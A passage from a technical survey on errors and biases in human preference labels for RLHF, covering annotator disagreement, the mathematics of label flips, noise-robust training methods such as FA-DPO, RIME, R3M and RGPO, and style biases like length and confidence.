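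The committee is a doubtful standard because its reward models also learned from preference data. Yeh and colleagues name UltraFeedback as a typical source. GPT-4 labeled that dataset, and Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers. They add that GPT-4 also decided some of the correct answers in RewardBench, so choosing the models that score best on that test may favor those that share GPT-4's preferences. If all eight models have the same bias, they can unanimously disagree with a person who is right. The models also have to rank pairs of harmful replies when people would reject both, which probably explains some of the low agreement on harmlessness.

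The relabeling offers some independent support, because the more models rejected a label, the more often the relabelers rejected it. Yeh and colleagues also trained a language model on a cleaned version of the data. It won or tied 77% of comparisons with a model trained on the original data, but GPT-4 judged those comparisons. The 25% is better read as the share of labels worth checking than as an error rate.

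Even a model that agrees closely with people may share their biases. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated 900 replies from AI assistants. OpenAI's o3 agreed with their average rating better than individual crowdworkers agreed with the average of the others (0.583 versus 0.320 on another chance-corrected measure). A model that makes fewer random errors than a person will come closer to the average, even if that average is biased.

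### Disagreement without error

Zhang and colleagues studied comparisons on which annotators had chosen different answers, leaving out those with only ties and slight preferences. The comparisons they studied made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They read samples and coded the likely causes of disagreement, allowing more than one per comparison. Length was a likely cause in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. In one comparison, the two answers to whether gold or silver makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Annotators tend to favor longer answers overall, but individuals evidently differ about how much detail they want. Ambiguous prompts were a likely cause in about a fifth of cases. Errors in the answers, which some annotators may have missed or taken less seriously than others, appeared in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases.

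Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences. They inferred this from the texts without asking the annotators, and their own coding was only moderately consistent (κ just under 0.6). The effect on training is easier to verify, since standard reward models predicted about as strong a preference where annotators had disagreed as where they had agreed.

People may also disagree because they are answering different questions. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third something they can act on. A clearer question can help. *Safe RLHF* (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and safety separately, and agreement was 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety, versus 61.7% for a single overall preference. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images, revised instructions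 raised unanimous agreement among three experts on whether an answer was correct, from 61% to 75%. But instructions that dictate the answer, like the rules for judging the Hopper robot, will also raise agreement.

Different groups of people can also interpret an ambiguous text in systematically different ways, as *Beyond Consensus* (2026) notes. Telling such causes apart takes many judgments of the same item, because a two-to-one split among three annotators could reflect one person's mistake or a real division in the population. Most datasets have few judgments per item. In the summarization project, most comparisons went to a single labeler. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that later datasets typically have about three per item, and collects far more for its own. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) provides 2,582 prompts that at least ten people annotated.

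### Whether there was a preference to record

Both explanations, error and difference of taste, assume that the annotator preferred one answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check this first. They draw on sixty years of survey research to distinguish four kinds of response:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to give one. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that when people answered the same political questions months apart, many of their answers were close to random. The test is to repeat an identical item later.
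- A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever happens to stand out. People choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" than when they read "10% mortality rate." The test is to ask the same thing in other words.
- A measurement artifact comes from the task or from careless reading. Swapping the order of the answers can expose annotators who pick without reading properly. Different readings of a criterion are harder to find, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" is perfectly consistent. That takes interviews, or a statistical comparison of how different groups answer related items.
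- A genuine preference survives repetition and rewording, fits the person's answers to related questions, and predicts what they actually choose.

They recommend dropping or down-weighting non-attitudes, redesigning questions that produce constructed preferences, and fixing the task where artifacts appear. Only genuine preferences should get full weight as training data.

The researchers tried this on ratings from PRISM and from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They used software to find pairs of similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its ratings differed by 15 points or more. This was true of 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

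In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt and the reply were exactly the same each time. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts, and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The repeated ratings showed that people were inconsistent, but the researchers used the content to separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences. Their finding that trivial content produces non-attitudes therefore follows partly from their definitions.

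PluriHarms allowed a test of how wording affects ratings, though with only seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged three of the pairs to be equivalent, and on these, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request to raise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The other four pairs differed in harmfulness, so the 36% is not an error rate.

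The more consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts as more harmful than the other half did, by an average of 13.19 points out of 100. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half of that gap, although Ghafouri and colleagues say that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators shifts mean ratings by about 13 points. Some of the gap may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. No correct ratings exist to check either half against, and the researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

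Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, so inattention can't explain all of them. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't simply screen out a certain type of annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that a statistical model with separate error rates for annotators and items wouldn't solve the problem, because it would still treat an answer with no preference behind it as a noisy measurement of a preference.

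They do not extend the criticism to all of RLHF. They concede that annotators probably have stable preferences and report them reliably when one answer is clearly better than the other. The higher agreement on easy summaries supports this. Their evidence also comes from numerical ratings, and a rating can move 15 points without changing which of two answers a person would choose. The doubt is greatest for judgments about harm, politics and other contested values.

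### Changes in the annotator during the work

A label may also depend on how long the annotator has been working. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) studied three people who labeled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 at the start to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The rise was clearest for two of the three people, and agreement fell most steeply in the same late batches. The annotators may have tired and stopped deliberating, although a change in the mix of texts could also have lengthened the runs.

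That empirical evidence concerns sentiment labels, not preferences. The summarization project included the same type of preference comparison in most batches to check whether labelers' standards were shifting, and their choices stayed roughly constant. Such a check can reveal slow drift across the whole workforce but would probably miss fatigue within one session.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that distressing work leads annotators to favor replies that offer immediate comfort and validation. This is a hypothesis, and they propose an audit for it. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and they say that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited. They calculate that if 20% of labels come from strained annotators, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the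 comforting reply, the overall preference shifts by 3 points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not reduce that shift.

Their audit would check whether annotators' preferences drift with time on the task or after a series of distressing prompts, once it had ruled out changes in topic, model and instructions as causes. The most direct test needs records of each annotator's exposure, which only the companies and their vendors have.

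### What counts as a mistake

Whether a label is wrong depends on the annotator's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three possible roles, which lead to different judgments about the 100 annotators who split 70 to 30 between answers A and B.

If annotators are an extension of the designers, their job is to answer as the designers would. If the designers prefer B, all seventy annotators who chose A are mistaken. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences." Testing annotators against the designers' own labels makes sense in this role.

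Annotators can instead supply evidence about something the designers don't know, which is how Coyne reads Anthropic's 2022 project. If the question is factual, such as whether an answer is true, either group may be wrong, and agreement between independent annotators is some evidence of accuracy. If the question is what the community thinks, the thirty who sincerely prefer B have made no mistake, and the split in opinion is the result the designers were looking for. Errors would come from an unrepresentative sample or from a majority vote that discards the thirty's answers.

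As authorities, annotators are entitled to decide how the system should behave, somewhat like members of a small legislature. Coyne argues that this requires the group to be random or representative and the designers to agree to be bound by its decisions. There is then no correct answer independent of what the group decides, but an annotator can still press the wrong button or adopt an unreasonable reading of "harmful," and the designers can still choose the group unfairly.

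Coyne therefore advises against using agreement rates or the designers' labels to validate annotators who speak for the community or decide on its behalf. A company that wants the public's view but dismisses annotators who disagree with its staff discards the views it set out to collect. Instructions can also leave the annotators' role unclear. InstructGPT's labelers had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless," but part of their instructions did not specify whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own standards. Coyne suspects that such gaps partly explain the low agreement in the field, and recommends splitting the judgment into parts and deciding the annotators' role in each.

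Whatever role annotators play, it matters whether they agree with themselves over time. If a person would reverse a choice three days later, that choice is poor evidence of what the designers want or of what is true. It is also a weak basis for a decision, even when that person has the right to make it.

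## Random labeling errors: their effect on the learned reward and how to correct it

Random errors are the simplest kind to analyze because a single number, the flip rate ε, can describe them. If the labeling errors really are random and the learner knows ε, simple algebra is enough to work out how they distort the learned reward and how to undo the distortion.

### How flipped labels distort the reward

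Let p be the probability that the annotator prefers A to B. The recorded label is A if the annotator prefers A and the label does not flip, or if the annotator prefers B and it does. The probability of recording A is therefore

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

If ε is below 0.5, p′ is above 0.5 exactly when p is, so a learner with enough labels still ranks the two answers correctly. At ε = 0.5, every pair splits evenly and the labels carry no information, and when ε is above 0.5, the ranking reverses.

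Flips also shrink the gaps between rewards. The Bradley-Terry model converts the observed probability into a gap of ln(p′ / (1 − p′)). With a flip rate of 20%, the results are:

| True gap | p | p′ | Recovered gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 63.9% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 72.8% | 0.99 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 77.2% | 1.22 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 79.9% | 1.38 |

The recovered gap can never exceed ln 4, or about 1.39, because even a terrible answer wins 20% of the time.

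Large reward gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones, and this can change which policy looks best. A larger optimization strength η could make up for the shrinkage only if all gaps shrank in proportion. Suppose three outcomes are truly worth 0, 2 and 6, and the learner scores each by comparing it with the outcome worth 0. A policy that reaches 6 half the time and 0 otherwise earns 3 on average, more than a policy that always reaches 2. Under the recovered rewards, the first policy averages only 0.69 and the second 0.99, so training favors the worse policy even though the learner ranks all three outcomes correctly.

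Flips can also produce labels that no set of scores fits. Suppose A scores 3 above B and B scores 3 above C, so A scores 6 above C. At a flip rate of 20%, the gaps recovered from the labels are 1.22, 1.22 and 1.38, but the first two sum to 2.44. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit puts 0.90 between neighbors and 1.81 between A and C. It predicts that the better option wins 71% of comparisons between neighbors, when the labels show 77%, and 86% of those between A and C, when the labels show 80%. More labels would not remove this mismatch, because the formula leaves out the flips.

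More labels reduce the scatter that random errors cause, but the number needed rises quickly with the error rate. For two answers of nearly equal quality, a flip rate of ε means that reaching the same precision takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, or 2.8 times as many at 20% and 25 times at 40%. A simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% differed from the error-free labels. The scaling trend was the same as with error-free labels but noisier, and the researchers suspect that more comparisons would make it clearer. Errors drawn this way fall mostly on pairs of similar quality, so they do less harm than flips spread evenly across all pairs.

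### Several votes on each pair

One way to lower the flip rate is to have several people judge each pair and keep the majority's choice. Suppose each annotator is independently right 70% of the time. The majority of three is right if all three are right (0.7³ = 34.3%) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%), for a total of 78.4%. With five annotators, the majority is right 83.7% of the time.

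This calculation assumes that errors are independent. Suppose instead that annotators are right 90% of the time on half of the pairs and can only guess on the other half. They are still right 70% of the time on average, but three votes raise the figure only to 73.6%, five votes raise it to 74.6%, and no number of votes can raise it above 75%. If most annotators make the same mistake about a pair, extra votes make the wrong label more likely.

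Three votes on one pair take as much labeling as one vote on each of three pairs. A reward model already averages over similar pairs, so single votes may reduce random error about as well while covering more behavior. But only repeated votes on the same pair show directly where annotators disagree.

### Simulated annotators

To find out which errors do the most harm, researchers usually simulate them. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, provided a standard set of simulated annotators for this purpose:

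| Annotator | How it labels two clips |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
| Random | Follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, so it often picks the worse of two similar clips |
| Mistaken | Picks the better clip, but 10% of its labels flip |
| Short-sighted | Counts each moment 10% less than the next, so the end of the clip matters most |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
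| Indifferent | Declares a tie if the rewards are close |

In tests on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, two learning algorithms often performed poorly with the random and mistaken annotators, who give wrong labels. Skipped comparisons and ties did not cause this problem. On the harder four-legged robot, they even led to better results than perfect labels, which pick a winner however small the difference.

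The 10% result looks worse than what Ibarz and colleagues found in Atari games, where errors at about that rate did little harm in most games. However, their agents also had expert demonstrations to start from. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured the damage at several flip rates. They used the stronger of the two algorithms in B-Pref, PEBBLE, in which the agent explores on its own before it receives any labels. With perfect labels, a robot arm trained with PEBBLE pressed a button successfully in every trial. Its success rate fell to 93% at a flip rate of 10% and to 22% at 30%, even though the agent received twice as many labels at 30%. Short-sighted labels lowered the walking robot's score from 877 to 763 but made almost no difference to the button task.

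### Putting the flip rate into the loss

Several corrections change the loss function rather than the labels. Researchers often test them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO calculates a reply's reward by taking the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the reply's probability, then dividing by η. It then applies the Bradley-Terry formula to these rewards, so wrong labels cause the same distortion.

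Label smoothing replaces each label with a less certain one:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε) · loss(y) + ε · loss(opposite of y)

where y is the recorded label. With ε at 0.2, the learner treats a label for A as 80% A and 20% B. Once the predicted probability of A reaches 80%, the label no longer widens the gap. This keeps a network from becoming certain of a wrong label that it has memorized. But smoothing also shrinks the gaps a second time. In the earlier example, a true gap of 2 came out as 0.99 because of flips, and smoothing reduces it further to 0.56. Smoothing thus guards against overconfidence but does not correct the flips.

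The 2017 method's 10% allowance for random answers includes the flips in the prediction, so the labels are compared with p′ rather than p. With enough labels and the right ε, this recovers the true gaps. If the assumed ε is too low, the learned gaps are still too small. For example, assuming a 10% flip rate when the real rate is 20% turns a gap of 2 into 1.30. Assuming too high a rate can be worse. At an assumed flip rate of 30%, no answer should win more than 70% of the time, but the better answer in this pair wins 72.8%. No finite gap can produce that win rate under the assumption, so training keeps widening the gap.

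The unbiased loss subtracts what the flips contribute on average:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) · loss(y) − ε · loss(opposite of y)] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose the correct label is A. With probability 1 − ε the recorded label is A, and the numerator is (1 − ε) · loss(A) − ε · loss(B). With probability ε the recorded label is B, and A and B are swapped in the numerator. Averaging the two cases by their probabilities cancels the loss(B) terms and leaves (1 − 2ε) · loss(A). Dividing by the denominator, 1 − 2ε, gives loss(A), the same loss as an error-free label.

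This correction assumes that the flip rate is known and is the same for every pair, and it increases the variance of the updates. At a flip rate of 20%, the recorded label has a weight of 1.33 and its opposite a weight of −0.33. At 40%, the weights are 3 and −2, so each label changes the scores much more, even when the label is wrong. For two evenly matched answers, the variance at 40% is 25 times as large as without the correction. At 50%, the denominator in the weights is zero, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that no learning is possible at that rate.

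Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, show that the unbiased loss adds a constant push of ε/(1 − 2ε) toward the recorded choice, however large the reward gap between the two options already is. If every pair had many labels, the flipped ones would balance this push. But most pairs have only one label, and a network that can memorize the labels can keep lowering its loss by widening the gaps, including those that favor the wrong option.

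Xu and colleagues propose FA-DPO, which puts the flips into the prediction and estimates a separate flip rate for each pair from features such as the length of the replies. They trained a small language model on UltraFeedback after flipping up to 40% of its labels, then measured how often it ranked unaltered test pairs correctly:

| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
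| Ordinary DPO | 68.2% | 61.8% | 58.6% | 55.4% | 51.9% |
| Label smoothing | 67.2% | 62.6% | 59.0% | 56.7% | 53.9% |
| Unbiased loss | 70.1% | 65.9% | 61.7% | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 67.2% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 70.8% |

The unbiased loss helped at moderate flip rates but did worse than guessing when 40% of labels were flipped. Two likely reasons are that the loss has high variance and that the flips were not uniform. Xu and colleagues chose which labels to flip with a formula based on features of the replies. FA-DPO could find these flips, but the test favored it because it fits a formula of the same general kind.

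Without added flips, FA-DPO and ordinary DPO produced text of about the same quality. An AI judge preferred FA-DPO's replies to the starting model's 66.9% of the time, compared with 67.0% for ordinary DPO. The damage from flips varied greatly between datasets. Flipping the first 10% of labels lowered ordinary DPO's win rate by 7 points on UltraFeedback but by 53 points on HH Golden, whose preferred and rejected replies are much easier to tell apart.

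### Discarding labels that look wrong

Other methods try to identify which labels are wrong. They rely on the fact that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize exceptions, so a label with a high loss early in training is more likely than others to be a mistake.

RIME, the method that Cheng and colleagues propose, builds on PEBBLE and sorts the labels again at every update of the reward model:

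- It keeps a label if its loss is below a threshold. The threshold depends on the losses of the labels that RIME trusted in the previous update. It starts out lenient, because new behavior also causes high losses, and becomes stricter.
- It reverses a label if the reward model gives the recorded choice less than about one chance in 1,000.
- It ignores the labels in between, although they can return in a later update.

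Sorting works poorly if the reward model starts out untrained, so RIME first trains it to predict the bonus that the agent earns for exploring. The table shows scores for the two walking robots and success rates for the two robot-arm tasks, all at a flip rate of 30%.

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22.0% | 8.6% |
| PEBBLE with label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 27.8% | 4.2% |
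| PEBBLE without the highest-loss labels | 572 | 295 | 74.1% | 37.6% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80.0% | 58.5% |

Dropping the labels with the highest losses achieved most of the improvement on two of the four tasks. Label smoothing hardly helped, but Cheng and colleagues set it to a level suited to a flip rate of 5%. At a flip rate of 30%, RIME still benefited from more data, and doubling the number of labels raised its success rate on the button task from 39% to 80%. Results varied widely between runs, especially on the hammer task.

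These errors were uniform flips, which are easier for a filter to detect because they often contradict an otherwise clear pattern. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested RIME with errors that depend on the clips. At a 10% error rate, these errors lowered RIME's average score more than uniform flips did in 83% of cases, though the differences were often small compared with the variation between runs.

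Where the errors fall can matter more than how many there are. Li and colleagues tested RIME on a simulated running robot with 40% of the labels wrong. It scored 309 when the labels were flipped uniformly at random, but only 2 when the errors fell on pairs that the current reward model scored as nearly equal. The reward model has no strong prediction for such pairs, so wrong labels are hard to detect, and these are also the pairs from which it has most to learn. On a walking robot, RIME scored 360 when the errors fell on clips with similar movements, three times its score with uniform flips. Similar clips usually deserve similar rewards, so ranking them wrongly does little harm.

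On one simple task, a real AI annotator's errors followed the less harmful pattern. A small vision-language model compared images of a pole balancing on a cart and got 46% of the labels wrong, mostly when the images were similar. The agent trained with these labels still scored −201, where zero is roughly the best possible score, compared with −2,237 with the same share of labels flipped uniformly at random. On a harder soccer task, the same model's labels were about as inaccurate, and the agent learned almost nothing.

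Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three algorithms that have no filter. RIME failed to come out best in 94% of cases on the running robot, 63% on the walking robot and 56% on the four-legged robot.

### Why filtering can delete correct labels

A filter that discards every label contradicting the reward model also discards correct labels when the model is wrong. Suppose the model ranks 95% of pairs correctly and 10% of labels are flipped at random. Then 9.5% of all labels (0.95 × 0.10) are flipped labels that contradict a correct ranking, and 4.5% (0.05 × 0.90) are correct labels that contradict a wrong ranking. Nearly a third of the discarded labels are therefore correct. On the pairs that the model ranks wrongly, the filter would remove all the correct labels and leave only the flipped ones.

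The labels that a filter is at risk of wrongly removing often come from experts or people with minority preferences. If one annotator in ten knows enough medicine to spot a dangerous error in a fluent answer, the other nine labels train the reward model to prefer that answer, and the expert's label looks like a mistake. When 30% of people sincerely prefer response B to response A, a filter can treat their labels as errors by people who prefer A. Removing some of those labels makes the reward model more confident that A is better, so the remaining labels for B look even more suspicious in the next round of filtering.

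In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use more context to decide which ratings to drop. Their method, SelectiveRM, works with ratings of single answers and matches each recorded rating with the reward model's predictions for answers of similar meaning. Each match has a penalty that grows as the answers differ more in meaning and as the rating differs more from the prediction. The method finds the set of matches with the lowest total penalty for a fixed share of the data and ignores the rest. A share close to one minus the flip rate worked best, so the user still needs a good estimate of that rate.

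With artificially flipped labels in the training data, SelectiveRM lowered the mean squared error on HelpSteer, a human-rated dataset, from 0.083 to 0.063. The best of 15 other noise-correction methods reached 0.066. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety ratings for answers, SelectiveRM lowered the error from 0.089 to 0.057, and the best alternative reached 0.062. When Pan and colleagues used these safety ratings to train a language model, its score on one safety test, as judged by another AI model, rose from 0.727 to 0.745.

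SelectiveRM assumes that a correct rating agrees with the ratings of similar answers more than a wrong rating does. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail if the errors resemble a systematic pattern. For example, if people consistently overrate confident answers, the wrong ratings of those answers will agree with each other, and a correct rating will differ from them.

### Treating wrong labels as rare exceptions

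Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep every label but limit its influence. Their method, R3M, adds a correction δ to the reward gap in each comparison:

P(recorded choice) = 1 / (1 + e^−(gap + δ))

The gap is the reward of the recorded choice minus that of the rejected one. A large correction δ to this gap can account for a surprising label without any change to the rewards. A penalty of λ times the size of δ keeps most of these corrections at zero. When δ is chosen to minimize the penalized loss, the slope of the loss with respect to the gap is never greater than λ in size, which limits each label's influence on the rewards. Without δ, the slope approaches 1 in size for labels that strongly contradict the reward model, so setting λ to 0.5 cuts their influence by about half.

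The method provably recovers the true reward if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. A few hundred planted labels in an ever larger dataset would meet this condition. But if careless annotators flip a constant 10% of labels, the number of wrong labels grows as fast as the dataset, and part of the error bound never shrinks.

R3M nevertheless improved results in simulations that break this condition. With the most random annotator that Bukharin and colleagues tried, a hopping robot trained the ordinary way earned 36% as much reward as one trained on the true reward, and R3M raised this to 65%. R3M did worse than the ordinary method in just one case, where only about 6% of the labels were wrong.

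Bukharin and colleagues also tested their method on human labels without adding any flips. An AI judge preferred its dialogue replies to the starting model's 64.1% of the time, compared with 59.9% for ordinary DPO. For summaries, the rates were 62.1% and 57.7%. Filtering out suspicious labels and training again did about as well on summaries (62.6%), with twice the computation, but did worse than ordinary DPO on dialogue (55.1%). Each test used 800 prompts, so chance could explain much of these differences.

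### Estimating who is reliable

If the data include who gave each label, a learner can give more weight to annotators who are usually right. Suppose one annotator, who is right 90% of the time, chooses A, and two others, who are each right 60% of the time, choose B. The first vote gives odds of 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1, for A. Each of the others gives odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 to 1, for B, and together they give 2.25 to 1. If neither answer was more likely beforehand and the errors are independent, the combined odds are 9/2.25, or 4 to 1, for A. A majority vote would choose B, but it would take six of the weaker annotators to outweigh the stronger one.

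Nobody knows the annotators' accuracies in advance, but in 1979 Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate them together with the correct answers, using expectation-maximization. This procedure starts with a guess about each annotator's accuracy and uses it to calculate how likely each possible answer is to be correct. It then re-estimates the accuracies from those probabilities and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

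Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collective Preference Optimization*, combine this procedure with the training of a language model. Their method, also known as RE-PO, does not need several people to judge the same pair, because the model's own prediction acts as another vote. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of p and the annotator is right with probability q, the probability that the label is correct is

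w = pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

If an annotator is right 80% of the time and the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 18%, then w, the estimated probability that the label is correct, is 47%. Training weights the recorded choice by w and the opposite choice by 1 − w. The annotator's new estimated accuracy is the average w across all their labels.

Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true accuracies if the model's predicted probabilities match the true probabilities. A model in training does not meet this condition. If it has learned the majority's mistakes, annotators who share them will appear reliable and gain influence, which will reinforce the mistakes. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method also treats lasting differences of opinion as noise around a collective preference. They applied it to four training methods and two language models, and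 the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a public test with an AI judge, rose by up to 7 points.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the 1979 procedure and uses real labels from several people per pair. Its method, RGPO, estimates how often each annotator chooses A, B or a tie when the correct answer is A, when it is B and when it is a tie. These estimates capture habits such as calling too many ties. RGPO then drops the pairs whose most probable answer is a tie and gives less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree.

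On MultiPref, RGPO raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO from 35.6% to 38.3% on AlpacaEval 2 (length-corrected) and from 43.7% to 46.6% on Arena-Hard, a harder test. Dropping the labels that annotators felt least confident about gave 36.1% and 45.2%. With other models and training methods, the effect of RGPO ranged from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of 20. The largest gain came where ordinary training had made the model much worse.

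The share of ties rose from 12% under a simple vote to 29% on MultiPref and 32% on HelpSteer2, the datasets in which Zhang and colleagues attributed most disagreement to individual preferences. Leaving out contested pairs may therefore be reasonable, but then the model learns nothing from them about how opinion is divided. "Reliability" here means agreement with the inferred consensus, so people with unusual tastes will receive low scores.

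The estimates also need enough labels from each person. Most of the 227 annotators in MultiPref scored between 0.5 and 0.8, compared with about 0.33 for guessing. The lowest scores mostly belonged to people who had labeled very few pairs. HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used the position of each rating in the data in place of annotator IDs.

An annotator who is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one who is right 90% of the time, if the learner reverses the labels. Someone who misread the instructions, for example, might consistently mark the worse answer. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) points out that filtering out unreliable annotators discards this information. Its method gives each annotator a rationality parameter β, which can be negative. The learner raises β for annotators who agree with the learned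 reward, moves it toward zero for those who guess, and makes it negative for those who consistently disagree.

Reversing the sign of every reward and every β leaves all predictions unchanged, so we cannot tell from the labels alone which version is right. The method therefore assumes that reliable annotators outnumber reversed ones. When they did in simulations, it found the right version about 99% of the time, and it outperformed PEBBLE and RIME on four robot tasks. If most annotators are reversed, however, the method can learn to do the opposite of what people want.

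Even a good annotator may be unreliable on certain topics. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry model for how well an annotator's feedback is likely to match their true preferences. Where annotators were likely to misjudge answers, the resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy. The adjustment requires some estimate of what each annotator knows.

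### Error rates in real human labels

Most of these corrections require a known or estimated flip rate, and estimates for real labels vary widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the rate at 5% to 20% in most real cases. R3M assigned a correction to 1.2% of the labels in Anthropic's dialogue data. Pan and colleagues used a program for detecting mislabeled data, which flagged 39% of the same dataset and 48% of another based on Reddit votes. A human check by Yeh and colleagues suggested that less than 5% of Anthropic's labels were clearly wrong. The automated figures depend on what each method counts as suspicious and should not be used as flip rates without a human check.

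A low figure can also be misleading when the labels come from a single AI annotator, which can make the same mistake every time. The program flagged only 6% of UltraFeedback, and Pan and colleagues took this as a sign that its labels were clean enough to test against, but those labels came from GPT-4.

Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to teach the Hopper robot to do backflips. The students were told only the goal, and nearly 40% of their labels contradicted a reward function that experts had written. RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row from 100 of these labels, while PEBBLE did much worse. Some of the contradictions may not have been mistakes, since in the 2017 experiments human preferences had produced a more elegant backflip than a hand-written reward.

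The highest error rates come from two datasets in which people compared clips of a simulated robot hand turning a pen. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that 60% of the labels in one dataset and 55% in the other contradicted the true reward. The researchers treat these contradictions as noise and compare them with random flips they added to other tasks, where performance dropped as the flip rate approached 50%. But annotators who guessed on every pair would be right about half the time. If the excess over 50% is more than sampling error, the annotators were judging by something other than the reward, or many of them were making the same mistake, and correcting for random flips can't fix either problem.

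## Shared biases: how optimization amplifies what annotators wrongly favor

The corrections for random errors work only if wrong labels are scattered. If most annotators make the same mistake, their labels form a pattern, and a reward model learns it like any other. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a consistent bias can remain after averaging even when annotators judge independently.

### Confidence, formatting and length

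Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They instructed language models to answer either assertively or cautiously, and crowdworkers who did not know about these instructions marked errors in the answers. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, partly because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

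Other crowdworkers rated the same answers for overall quality. These ratings rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68) and with complex language (0.53), although better answers may simply sound more assertive. In a separate set of 900 answers, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. So an error may have little effect on which answer people prefer, even when they can spot it.

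Preferences about style vary between groups of annotators. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) searched seven preference datasets for recurring differences between the two replies in a pair, without deciding in advance what to look for. It then estimated how much each difference changed a reply's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate |
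|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a public site where users vote on models' replies | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| Community Alignment, from annotators in five countries | Optimistic framing that leaves out criticism | +12 points |
| Reddit votes | Definitive answer without qualifications | +8 points |
| PRISM | Definitive opinions instead of neutrality | −8 points |
| Anthropic's dataset | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 points |

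These figures are correlations, and annotators may be right to reject a reply that deflects the question. Movva and colleagues also left out questions with objectively correct answers, so the figures don't show how often people chose style over accuracy.

They controlled for length because its influence on preference labels was already well known. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site for comparing language models, warns that some users may vote without reading both replies carefully, relying instead on length, tone or formatting. It describes many such effects as tendencies of human judgment rather than annotation errors, and such tendencies are hard to remove during data collection.

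### Agreement with the user

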